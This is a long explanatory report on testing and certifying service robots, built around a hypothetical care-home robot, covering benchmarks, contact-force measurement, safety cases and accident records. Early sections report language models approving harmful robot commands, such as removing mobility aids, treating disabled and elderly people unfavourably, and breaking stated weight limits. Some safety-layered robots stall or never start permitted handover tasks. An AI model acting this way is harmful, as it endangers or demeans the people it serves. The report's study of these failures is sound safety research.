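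Given a written scenario, the best models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging an action's effects, with top scores of 74% for its effect on the risk and 66% for the severity of any remaining injury. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate on videos than on text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate.

The researchers also asked the models for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, during which the care-home robot can travel 0.75 m. Smaller models respond faster but generally scored lower. Hansen and Xu (2026) likewise stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a robot's decisions must keep pace with the physical world.

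The models did worst on the test of the robot's own limits. For example, the researchers told a model that it could not lift more than 20 kg and asked it to point to the objects it could lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers included an object that broke the limit. Training a model on just 200 examples with the reasoning written out brought its violations below those of every major model tested, so this weakness may be fairly easy to reduce, and newer models may already do better. A load sensor in the care-home robot's arm would enforce its 2 kg limit regardless of how well the model did.

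Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model will refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help could be especially valuable in a care home, where a nurse is usually available.

### Language models asked to direct robots

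ASIMOV mostly tests for injuries and obvious misjudgements. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) also examined whether a robot would treat people differently because of who they are.

The first part of the study gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, short descriptions of a robot's task, changing only the description of the person, and measured how likely each model was to choose each response. When asked which facial expression a robot should display, Mistral 7B chose sadness for "old" and "elderly" people and happiness or surprise for most others. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in a joint task. When it had to choose someone to cook dinner, it always preferred a person without a disability, even when the disability was irrelevant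 to cooking. A care-home robot with these biases could demean residents every day while staying within all limits on force and speed.

In the second part, the researchers tested whether models rated harmful or impossible instructions as acceptable or feasible. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every tested model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The approved commands included taking away people's mobility aids, which could easily cause a resident who depends on a walking frame to fall.

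GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are now old models, and the discrimination tests used text, so they show what instructions a model might give a robot. For harmful instructions, Azeem and colleagues used a strict criterion, considering a system unsafe if they could find a single prompt on which it failed dangerously. Almost any system that accepts free-form speech would eventually fail, so this criterion is poor at ranking models, but it supports their argument that developers should assess a general-purpose model for a particular setting if they can't show that it is safe everywhere. The care home could limit the robot to a list of errands, which would also limit the damage from a bad judgement. People can also prompt robots driven by language models to act unsafely, so their makers should keep the physical limits outside the model's control.

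### Tests on moving robots in 2026

Newer evaluations test what robots do as well as how models answer questions. Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. In one task, the robot must put a cup on a coaster while a laptop is in the way. In another, a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards it. Others test whether the robot remembers a detail from an earlier request, such as an allergy. The researchers counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counted even if the knife didn't fall.

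The researchers also tested a safety layer called LEASH, which evaluates the meaning of tasks and actions, whereas a barrier function uses distances. The main model receives a written safety policy. A second model with the same policy uses the camera images to score the safety of the task, each proposed action, and each pouring movement or opening of the gripper. If the score is too low, the software blocks that step.

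| Main model | Simulated runs with harm, without and with LEASH | Real runs with harm out of 13, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 5, 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 2, 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10, 5 |

Even the best models caused harm or potential harm in about a tenth of simulated runs without the added layer. The improvement with LEASH is large, but the absence of harm in the real robot's 13 runs is weak evidence, because a robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 without any. The same team designed the benchmark and the layer and judged the outcomes, so an independent repeat would help. The team also did not test the written policy and the checking model separately, so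 it's unclear how much the rules contributed.

Some of the remaining harm came from clumsy movement. GPT-6 Luna collided with people in simulation, and Grok 4.7 hit the table and its own wrist camera. Better rules won't fix clumsiness, but a conventional safety layer that limits the robot's speed, its force and where it can move could reduce the damage.

With LEASH, each of the four best models on the real robot safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, but none could move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. In some runs the robot lifted its arm and then stopped, and in others it never started. Caution with knives is reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues saw a wider difficulty in balancing safety with working alongside people. This matters for the care-home robot because much of its job is handing objects to people. A low harm rate also means little if the robot hardly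 does anything. One robot-control service caused no harm in simulation but safely completed only 28.2% of its runs.

The speed of these checks limits what they can do. In early tests, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds to review one action, so the team switched to smaller models that return only a score. The smaller models added less than 2% to the average run of about four minutes. Such a check can stop a robot from setting off with the wrong cup, but it is too slow for the protective stop in the corridor, which has to react in a tenth of a second.

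In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that rule-following tests and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and makes a safe decision. This criticism applies to the first ASIMOV benchmark, where a model could reject an instruction for the wrong reason and still score a point. Their own benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a situation over time.

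### Whether anyone can rate a rule in English

Supporters of constitutions can argue that written rules cover hazards that no committee listed, are easy to add and remain readable to the people they protect. A nurse's judgement has no assigned performance level either. A care home trains and supervises its nurses and has a second person check the most dangerous medicines, and it could treat a robot's judgement in much the same way.

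Sceptics reply that a certifier needs a failure rate under stated conditions. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own scheme for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient". The benchmark tests a model's behaviour, but it doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

Suppose a language model reviews one action a minute, and protection from a hazard depends entirely on its answer. To stay within the upper limit for PL d, one dangerous failure per million hours, the model could make at most one dangerous error in 60 million reviews. Zhu and colleagues tested each set-up in 276 simulated runs, far too few to show an error rate that low. Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Higher scores would help, but someone would still have to show that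 errors are that rare in a real building, with residents and requests that the benchmark never included.

The sceptics are right about certification, but the constitution's rules are still worth including. A manufacturer might, however, weaken another safeguard because the rules exist, for example by accepting PL d for the protective stop on the grounds that the model will avoid frail people. The risk assessment should not count the constitution as risk reduction, just as it does not count the policy.

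For semantic hazards there may be no rated safeguard, so the manufacturer has to decide for each errand whether a constitution is enough. It may be enough to stop the robot from putting a cushion on a heater, if staff are nearby and the heater is not very hot. It isn't enough for medicines, so the robot shouldn't carry them unless the manufacturer can fit something like the barcode lock.

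## Testing a robot and judging the evidence

Once the manufacturer has chosen its safeguards, from the laser scanner to the barcode lock on the pill cup, it has to show that they work. It must also convince people who didn't see the tests, such as an assessor, an insurer and the care home's manager.

### The order of work

Engineers start with a *traceability table*, which links each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to a check, and each check to a dated result. For the care-home robot, one row might link "robot hits a resident from behind at the dining-room door" to the required stopping distance, the test of that distance, and the dated measurements. An empty cell means nobody has checked that requirement.

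The checks start with cheap, harmless ones and progress to those that involve people. An engineer first inspects the robot against its drawings, looking for sharp edges and checking that the cables of the two stop channels run separately. She then calculates what she can, such as how often the stop is expected to fail and whether the robot will tip over with its arm stretched out and a full jug in its gripper.

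Next comes *fault injection*, in which testers break things on purpose. They unplug one channel of the scanner, tape over its window, freeze its signal so that the corridor always looks empty, or disconnect a brake. Each time, the robot should stop or refuse to drive. If it notices 18 of 20 dangerous faults, its self-tests have caught 90% of them, and the engineers can compare that with the coverage they assumed in their calculations. (A proper figure gives more weight to the faults that happen more often.)

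Stopping distance needs testing in the worst conditions in the home. In the earlier stop-button example, the robot braked at 1.25 m/s² and just met its 0.5 m limit on a level floor. On a wheelchair ramp that drops 1 m for every 12 m travelled, gravity cancels about two-thirds of that braking. If the brakes can't supply any more force, the robot rolls about 1.25 m before stopping, which a test on a level floor alone would not reveal.

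The engineers then measure contact forces before trying the robot with real users, first staff and then consenting residents with a carer beside them. In this order, no resident meets the robot until its stop has worked despite a fault. The order also avoids repeated work, because a change to the brakes or the arm would invalidate measurements already taken.

### Measuring a contact

Testers measure a robot's impact with an instrument that imitates the body part being hit. A plain force gauge bolted to a wall would give the wrong reading, because steel doesn't yield as a body does. The robot hits a plate that slides on guides, with a spring behind the plate and a force sensor behind the spring. A soft pad on the front of the plate stands in for skin and muscle, and a thin film on the pad records pressure. By changing the spring and the pad, the tester can use the same instrument to represent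 different body parts, such as a chest or a hand.

ISO (2023) set out the method in ISO/PAS 5672, a specification to help people apply Annex N of the industrial standard, ISO 10218-2. It covers pinching and crushing, free impacts, calibration, analysis and the test report. It also covers professional use in service environments, so it seems to fit a care home better than the industrial standard does. ISO excludes consumer and medical robots but notes that testers can apply the methods to them if they consider this suitable. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes the same kind of measurement for protecting therapists and bystanders.

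An earlier protocol from COVR, an EU-funded project on robots in shared spaces, shows what a tester does. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) deals with a factory arm that traps part of a worker against something solid. Applied to the care-home robot's arm, with the base standing still, the main steps would be:

1. Warm the robot up for an hour, load the final program and fit the real gripper and cup.
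2. Switch off any feature that softens a collision but has no safety rating.
3. Fix the instrument where the resident's hand would be, on a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, facing the oncoming gripper squarely.
4. Back the arm up far enough to reach its normal speed, start recording and let it hit.
5. Repeat twice, so that there are three results.
6. Take the highest force in the first half second as the transient value and the highest after that as the quasi-static value.

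A film that records only the peak pressure can't show when the peak occurred, so its reading has to meet both limits. The arm fails if any reading exceeds a limit. Any later change to the program requires a new test.

The hardest part is choosing where to measure, and ISO/PAS 5672 does not specify how to identify contact hazards. The tester has to take the hazards from the risk assessment and look for the worst combination of speed, arm position, load, shape and body part. Suppose the arm could trap someone in five places: at a bed rail, a table, an armrest, a wall and a door frame. Testing two body parts in each place, with the gripper empty and then full, takes 20 set-ups, or 60 measurements at three per set-up. The mobile base needs separate tests. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes measuring clamping forces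 and braking distances where a mobile robot could pin someone against a wall or shelving.

#### How far to trust the reading

Two good instruments can give different readings for the same impact. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, tested three commercial models with a motor-driven plunger and with a pendulum that delivered a known energy. Peak forces differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. One model had a heavier moving plate, about 1.5 kg, which overshot its resting point on fast pulses, raising the peak 10% to 25% above the steady value. The differences grew with softer pads, partly because one manufacturer used foam where the others used rubber of the same nominal hardness. The researchers did not study the pressure films.

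If one instrument measures 265 N from the care-home robot's arm, another might therefore measure about 290 N, which is over the 280 N limit for a worker's chest. A sensible manufacturer would aim for 250 N or less and name the instrument, spring and pad in its report.

How people run a test can matter far more than the instrument they use. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that 60 impacts on one device at 0.4 m/s produced 98 ± 44 N, against a limit of 140 N. The paper attributes the wide spread to how squarely the robot hit the device and exactly when the stop command took effect, and it concludes that the robot was safe under the ISO standard. But if the 44 N is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one in six was over the limit. The researchers had also put foam on the device and estimated that forces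 without it would be 20% higher, which would put about one in three over. This robot would probably have failed under COVR's rule, which uses the highest reading.

How firmly to mount the instrument is still disputed. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, reviewed 68 studies and concluded that rigid mounts create unrealistic pressure spikes, and that commercial flat films can saturate and add stiffness. A rigid mount makes sense for a hand trapped against a table, because the hand can't move. For a standing person who can recoil, ISO/PAS 5672 has one method that uses a movable measuring unit and another that converts the result from a fixed unit.

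### Why a clean test proves so little about rare failures

These tests show what the robot does when its parts work or when a tester has deliberately broken one. The manufacturer also has to show that the stop very rarely fails on its own, and it can't do that by running the robot and waiting for a failure.

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the tester needs a run so long that a robot at exactly that rate would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

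T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 × 1,000,000 hours

One robot would have to run day and night for 342 years without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots could run the same number of hours in 125 days, but hardly any manufacturer would build a thousand before knowing whether the design was safe. One dangerous failure per million hours is only the upper limit for PL d. The upper limit for PL e, the level required for the corridor collision, is ten times lower, so the thousand robots would need almost three and a half years. A single failure during the test raises the required running time by more than half.

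Even these figures are optimistic. A robot whose stop has failed looks normal in an empty corridor, so the hours count only if something regularly triggers the stop. The calculation also assumes that all the robots are identical and stay that way. If the manufacturer changes the braking software on day 100, the earlier hours provide little evidence about the new version.

By the same arithmetic, limits on more common events take fewer trials to verify. To show with 95% confidence that residents flinch on fewer than 1 pass in 50, observers need about 150 passes without a flinch. They can collect these in a few days, but the passes must involve more than one resident, since one person may be unusually calm. Pass marks can also mislead. The robot's voice command has to work in at least 95 of 100 trials, but a command with a true failure rate of 10% would still pass about 6% of the time by chance.

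### What fills the gap

For rare failures, engineers combine several kinds of indirect evidence, starting with data on components. A brake wears out with use rather than time, so a laboratory can age it quickly. If the care-home robot brakes 100 times a day, it will brake 365,000 times in ten years. A test rig that applies the brake every five seconds can do that in three weeks. Makers of scanners and relays also have failure records from thousands of units. All these figures apply only to the conditions in which they were collected, and test rigs rarely reproduce accidents such as spilled tea.

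The architecture analysis then combines those rates, as in the earlier example of two channels with a daily self-test. The weak point is the share of failures that would disable both channels, which engineers usually estimate. Fault injection can show that the self-tests work, but not how often a spill will disable both channels.

*Simulation* can cover far more situations than physical testing. The manufacturer could simulate 100,000 encounters at corridor corners, varying walking speed, floor grip and scanner noise. Suppose the robot comes closest to hitting people when someone comes out of a bedroom pulling a drip stand. Engineers can then stage that encounter with a dummy on a rail. If the simulation predicted a gap of 0.30 m and they measure 0.12 m, the model is wrong about the encounter with the least room for error.

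Engineers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with measurements. They should write each prediction down before they measure, so that they aren't tempted to adjust the model to match the result. The comparison is necessary because calculations can underestimate contact force. For two of the robot arms tested in *ISO/TS 15066*, a 2022 paper on interpretations of the specification of that name, the calculated force was more than 100 N below the measured force. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 does not let integrators replace physical measurement of contact limits with simulation or calculation. Integrators may use simulation to find where a collision could happen.

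The manufacturer still has to explain why this evidence shows that the robot is safe. It can do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case instead of prescribing a fixed set of tests with pass marks. The developer has to state its claims, give the reasoning and evidence for each, and have someone independent assess the result.

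One claim for the care-home robot might be that it stops before it reaches a resident in the corridor. That claim rests on several others:

- The scanner detects her, including when she is behind a walking frame.
- The stop fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours.
- The robot brakes within the calculated distance on every floor in the building.
- People in the building approach it no faster than the calculation assumes.

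The argument is easier to attack when it is laid out this way. Someone who knows the building will point out that the third claim is false on the ramp and the fourth is false for a running child. The manufacturer could then bar the robot from the ramp and allow extra distance in case a child runs. The usual objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion and look for evidence that supports it. This is a real weakness, and the best remedy is probably to pay somebody to look for flaws in the argument. But a list of passed tests has the same weakness, which is harder to see because nobody has written down what the tests are supposed to prove.

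### A three-year trial in public places

The study of everyday robots by Memmesheimer and colleagues shows what happens when experts try to test service robots without a standard made for them. A panel from seven institutions followed three robots from 2023 to 2025. One recommended books in a library, one picked up cigarette ends and bottle caps in parks, and one swept a pedestrian underpass. After a workshop to agree on what to measure, the panel held two one-day events for each robot, one under controlled conditions and one in a public place. The panel judged how well the robots did their jobs, how they dealt with people, how safe they were and whether anyone could make money from them.

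The samples were tiny. The library robot's score for conversation rose from 35.7% in the laboratory to 43.2% in the library, but each figure comes from a single conversation. The safety tests took place only at the controlled events:

| Robot | What the panel tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Library assistant | Nothing demanding, since it stayed attached to its charger | None |
| Park cleaner | Detection by camera, collisions at 0.3 m/s, emergency stop | Camera detected most objects but missed a thin chrome pipe; stop worked; a faster remote-controlled mode hit too hard |
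| Underpass sweeper | Detection by laser scanner, emergency stop, edge of a staircase | Passed all three |

The remote-controlled mode is the most instructive result. A certificate based on the autonomous mode could have been accurate without covering this hazard. The panel noticed another hazard outside the safety tests, while judging how the park cleaner dealt with people. The robot sometimes turned so quickly that anyone nearby had to jump out of the way.

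The panel found no suitable test objects in existing standards. The test objects for industrial sensors are mostly cylinders and cones that represent an adult's body or legs, some covered in a black material as dark as corduroy trousers. None represents a child, a walking aid, or a thin shiny object that is hard for sensors to detect. The panel therefore made its own, including a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and the chrome pipe, which represented the leg of a charcoal grill. The care-home robot's manufacturer would need to make a test object for a walking frame, whose metal legs might also be hard to detect. Existing standards also give little guidance on crowds or indirect harm, such as a litter robot sucking up someone's medical supplies or knocking over a lit grill.

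The panel had planned to validate safety in the public trials but dropped the plan. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that the robots had not changed since the controlled tests and that real-scenario testing was out of scope. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their admission that developers kept working on the robots throughout and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. The panel also didn't test electrical safety or calculate how often the sweeper's safety functions might fail. So the study offers fairly good evidence about where the standards fall short, but very little about whether these three robots are safe in public.

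Memmesheimer and colleagues recommend a shared procedure for choosing and recording measures, instead of one fixed set for all service robots. They insist that good scores on other measures must never make up for poor safety. That seems right, although a shared procedure gives each developer more freedom to choose flattering measures than a fixed set would.

### Declarations, test reports and certificates

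A buyer may see three kinds of document. A *self-declaration* is the manufacturer's statement that the robot complies, and is often the only basis for a CE mark. A *test report* records what a laboratory measured on a particular sample. A *third-party certificate* is an outside body's statement that a product meets a named standard. The body's assessors typically review the design documents or source code, then run practical tests.

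Outside assessors notice things that designers have stopped seeing, and they have less to lose if the launch is delayed. But the manufacturer pays them and decides what to submit. A self-declaration with the full test file attached can be better evidence than a certificate whose scope is undisclosed. Certifiers also usually examine one design or sample, so whether the robot delivered to a care home matches it depends on the factory's quality control.

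*MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), an announcement by the Californian company Mantis Robotics, is a useful exercise in reading such claims. The company describes its MR-1 as the first fast industrial arm without a fence to receive safety certification to those standards. The arm detects nearby people and objects and adjusts its speed.

| Question | What the company announced | What a buyer still has to ask |
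|---|---|---|
| Which part and edition? | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, without years | Whether it was the 2011 or the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 |
| Which functions? | 47 safety functions, all PL d | What size, material and speed of object the detection covers |
| Which configuration? | 5 kg load, 900 mm reach, up to 10 m/s | Which software version, and how fast the arm may move with people near |
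| Arm or application? | The arm; no mention of ISO 10218-2 | Who assesses the tool, the workpiece and the site |
| Who assessed it? | SGS Fimko, a Finnish certification body | The certificate's number, scope and expiry date |

The edition matters because the 2011 text didn't deal with cyber threats. Either edition was plausible in February 2026, since the new one had been out for a year but the EU had not yet listed it. The part of the standard matters even more. The headline refers to "ISO 10218", but the details mention only Part 1, which treats the arm as an incomplete machine, so the company's phrase "safe-out-of-the-box" can't apply to any tool a customer attaches.

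Mantis Robotics presents its arm's CE mark as showing compliance with EU machinery requirements, but under machinery law, incomplete machines get a declaration of incorporation instead of a CE mark. The company may have declared the arm as a complete machine, or the mark may relate to other laws, such as the one on electromagnetic interference. A buyer can find out by asking the company for its declaration.

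At 10 m/s, a 5 kg load alone carries 250 joules, more than eight times the energy of the whole care-home robot at full speed. Safety therefore depends on the arm detecting people early enough to slow down, and a buyer most needs to see the limits of that detection. This doesn't suggest that the company has done anything wrong, since press releases are short and the certificate may well cover every question in the table. The announcement is decent evidence that an independent body has examined the arm, but a factory manager can't tell from it whether her own workplace would be safe.

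### Signs of weak evidence

Suppose the care home's manager reads in a brochure that a robot has run for "10,000 hours without an injury". By the calculation above, that record is consistent with up to one injury every 3,300 hours or so. At 5,000 hours a year, the robot could injure someone as often as every eight months. She should also ask where the robot spent those hours, because if it worked at night in a locked warehouse, there were no people nearby whom it could have injured.

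"Designed to meet" a standard means only that someone intended to comply, and a robot "tested to" a standard may have failed the test. An average contact force reported without the maximum or the spread could hide an impact hard enough to break a rib. Percentages without the number of trials also deserve suspicion, as do videos, because a company chooses which attempt to publish.

A test file with no failures should also worry her. Real testing nearly always reveals a problem, such as a scanner that misses a chrome pipe or a brake that is too weak for the ramp. If the manufacturer can't describe one failure and what it changed as a result, it probably tested only what it expected to work.

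The test report and the robot's settings screen should both give a software version, and she can compare the two in a few minutes. If they differ, the manufacturer needs to explain what changed and which tests it repeated.

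## Learning from accidents and changes after deployment

Tests before sale cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Accidents reveal others, and a software update can make the test records out of date, so the manufacturer's safety work continues for as long as its robots are in use.

### Deaths and injuries in official records

The first robot-related death in the United States happened in 1979 at a car plant, where an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The robot kept running, and nobody found the body for half an hour. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read each description to confirm that a robot was involved, and found 41 deaths in 26 years.

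In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person who died. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place. At least 24 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Fixed and mobile robots tend to cause different kinds of severe, non-fatal injury. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), by Sanders, Şener and Chen, identified 77 accidents in reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The care-home robot has both an arm and a moving base, so its manufacturer has to plan for both kinds of injury.

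South Korean records also suggest that people get hurt when they deal with something that has gone wrong. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) collected 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Maintenance accounted for 43%. Another 46% happened during operation, typically in abnormal tasks such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. In a care home, the equivalent is a carer pulling a blanket out of the robot's wheels.

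### How often a safeguard was missing or switched off

None of these counts gives a reliable rate for missing or bypassed safeguards, because the descriptions are too short. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest set of records, 1,076 insurance claims, and has the same problem. The robot was in a cage in 14% of the claims and had no cage in 31%, but in 55% the reviewers couldn't tell. A robot without a cage may still have had another safeguard, such as a laser scanner.

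Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering dangerous places. Classifying accidents this way can obscure design faults. A worker who reaches in to remove debris is taking the quickest way to do the job, and designers following ISO 12100 should foresee this. None of the three companies' risk assessments that Lee and colleagues studied considered operators' personal characteristics, such as their state of mind. In one assessment, 20 of 27 hazards needed immediate action, and the example given of such action is protective equipment, which should come after design changes and safeguards.

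Individual cases show how people get past a working safeguard. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* relays a 2019 OSHA record of a worker who, while troubleshooting a laser, entered a machine and closed its interlocked door behind him. An interlock normally stops a machine when its door opens, but it can't detect whether the person who closed the door is outside. At Tesla's factory in Texas, a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. According to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three robots on the line, and another worker had to press the emergency stop.

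### One death, step by step

In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in a warehouse in Washington State. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, describe what state investigators believe happened:

1. A piece of plastic, probably torn off a pallet, stuck to the forks. The forklift's sensors detected it, and the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm.
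2. The coordinator went to remove the plastic, apparently without pressing the emergency stop, which the forklift's manufacturer told people to do first.
3. He probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors couldn't detect him.
4. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically, and the forks came down and crushed him.

The design principle that applies most directly is preventing unexpected start-up. ISO 14118, a type B standard, covers it. Designers must give people a way to keep a machine still while they work in its danger zone. That includes parts that could fall, such as raised forks. OSHA's lockout rule, which applies to the employer, requires workers to cut off a machine's energy before servicing it, and unjamming counts as servicing. The international standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, did not exist until 2020.

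The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. All three depend on a worker remembering to press the emergency stop every time, even when the machine has stopped and looks safe. A designer could have protected him better with a sensor that covered the space under the forks, or a button that someone had to press before the forklift could restart.

The care-home robot could cause a similar accident. Suppose a dropped blanket stops it, a resident bends down to pull the blanket away, and the robot drives off as soon as the scanner is clear. The manufacturer can't require staff to press a button after every stop, because the robot stops for people dozens of times a day. But the manufacturer could let the robot continue by itself after someone has walked past, and require staff to restart it if an object has touched it or blocked it for more than a few seconds.

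### Humanoids in public in 2026

Several humanoid robots hit or endangered people this year, mostly at shows. In June, a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff responded slowly. The park paused the show, according to East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026). A month earlier, a robot at a school sports day in the same region tripped and then threw kicks near the other performers. Another G1 turned unexpectedly towards the front row during a dance and struck a child in the face with its outstretched arm, according to Infobae.

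In September, a humanoid robot kicked at the engineer who was operating it by remote control. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that a second kick knocked the controller out of his hands. Nobody was hurt, and the developers had not announced a cause. If the controller was the only way to stop the robot, that kick endangered the engineer and also took away his means of stopping it. A second person standing out of reach with a separate stop button would still have been able to stop the robot.

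A video rarely shows why a robot moved. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid robot. It then advanced on him, kicking, until staff held it back. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* points out that the robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could explain this, so the video is not evidence that the robot decided to attack.

Humanoid manufacturers told a Wall Street Journal reporter, in an article republished by Mint, that they knew of no serious injury or death. That is consistent with all these reports, but manufacturers know only what customers and the press tell them. The G1 weighs 35 kg, whereas some newer humanoids approach 90 kg, so a similar blow from one of them could do much more damage. Show organisers can prevent most of these incidents without a new standard by placing a barrier farther away than the robot's kicking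 reach plus the distance it could cover before someone stops it.

### Do standards reduce harm?

The best evidence that safety standards reduce robot injuries comes from Ohio, where robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. New robot safety standards were published in 2006, 2011, 2012 and 2016, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that they "may have played a role".

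The fall in claims may not be due to robot standards. The researchers couldn't calculate injury rates because they had no reliable count of workers for every employer. Claims could also have fallen because factories employed fewer people, because large employers left the state scheme to insure themselves, or because robots improved for commercial reasons. It would help to compare claims involving other machines in the same factories, such as presses and conveyors. If those also halved, robot standards would explain little of the fall.

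The Ohio figures also can't show whether robots that share space with people are more dangerous. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but their category was broad enough to include welding, and the earliest claims date from 15 years before ISO published detailed rules for collaborative applications.

Deaths are too rare to reveal much about whether a safety standard works. Layne found 9 deaths in the United States in 1998–2002, 9 in 2003–2007, 7 in 2008–2012 and 9 in 2013–2017. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so a steady number of deaths may mean that each robot became safer. But the installation figures cover the whole world while the deaths are only American, and neither count accounts for how many hours people spent near robots. Suppose a new standard cut the expected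 number of deaths in five years from 9 to 6. Without it, chance alone would still produce 6 or fewer about one time in five.

NIOSH, the federal research institute where Layne worked, had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more than he found over a longer period. Different definitions of a robot may explain some of the gap. Layne believes his figure is too low because he could find only cases whose descriptions contained his search words. Suresh and colleagues add that some workers don't file claims, for instance because they fear retaliation.

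All four studies cover people at work, overwhelmingly in factories, and only 12 of the Ohio claims came from healthcare and social assistance. Few robots with arms work in homes yet, so the lack of recorded injuries in homes isn't evidence that such robots are safe there. For the care-home robot, case histories are more useful than totals. The forklift death shows how an automatic restart can kill someone, though not how often this happens, and an engineer can check her own design for the same sequence.

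### Recording and reporting incidents

An *event recorder* stores what a robot sensed and did around an incident. The care-home robot's recorder could save data from 30 seconds before each stop, bump or tilt until 10 seconds after. It would need to record the scanner's distances, the commanded and actual speeds, the arm's position and load, the state of the brakes, and the software version. If a learned policy controls the robot, the recorder should also store the policy's commands, so an investigator can tell whether the policy or the safety layer was at fault.

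The recorder also has to take readings often enough. In the earlier chest example, the contact force peaked after about 0.03 seconds, so a recorder that took ten readings a second could miss the peak. With 20 signals of 4 bytes each and 1,000 readings a second, a 40-second event takes up 3.2 megabytes. A hundred events a day would fill a 64-gigabyte card in about 200 days. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because camera footage from bedrooms would show residents undressing. Scanner distances usually show how close someone was without identifying them.

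The EU's Machinery Regulation requires some record-keeping of this kind. A machine must keep a log of interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, for five years after each installation. A machine whose control system has self-evolving behaviour must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Authorities can request both records to check compliance. Neither rule gives a resident's daughter access, so the home should secure her access in the purchase agreement.

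The recorder could also supply the exposure data that the injury studies lack. If every robot counted its operating hours and its passes within 2 m of a person, the manufacturer could report injuries per 10,000 passes, and researchers could compare the rates of different models.

US employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a worker's hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. If the robot breaks a nurse's hip and she is admitted to hospital, the case enters the federal figures, but a resident's broken hip doesn't because she isn't an employee. The manufacturer should therefore require care homes to report every injury and near miss. Suresh and colleagues recommend including the robot's model number in each report, and Sanders and colleagues call for more structured descriptions.

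### When to recall

In the EU, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities immediately if the machine presents a risk. It therefore needs a register of where each robot is. The remedy may be a software fix, a new part or an order to stop using the robot.

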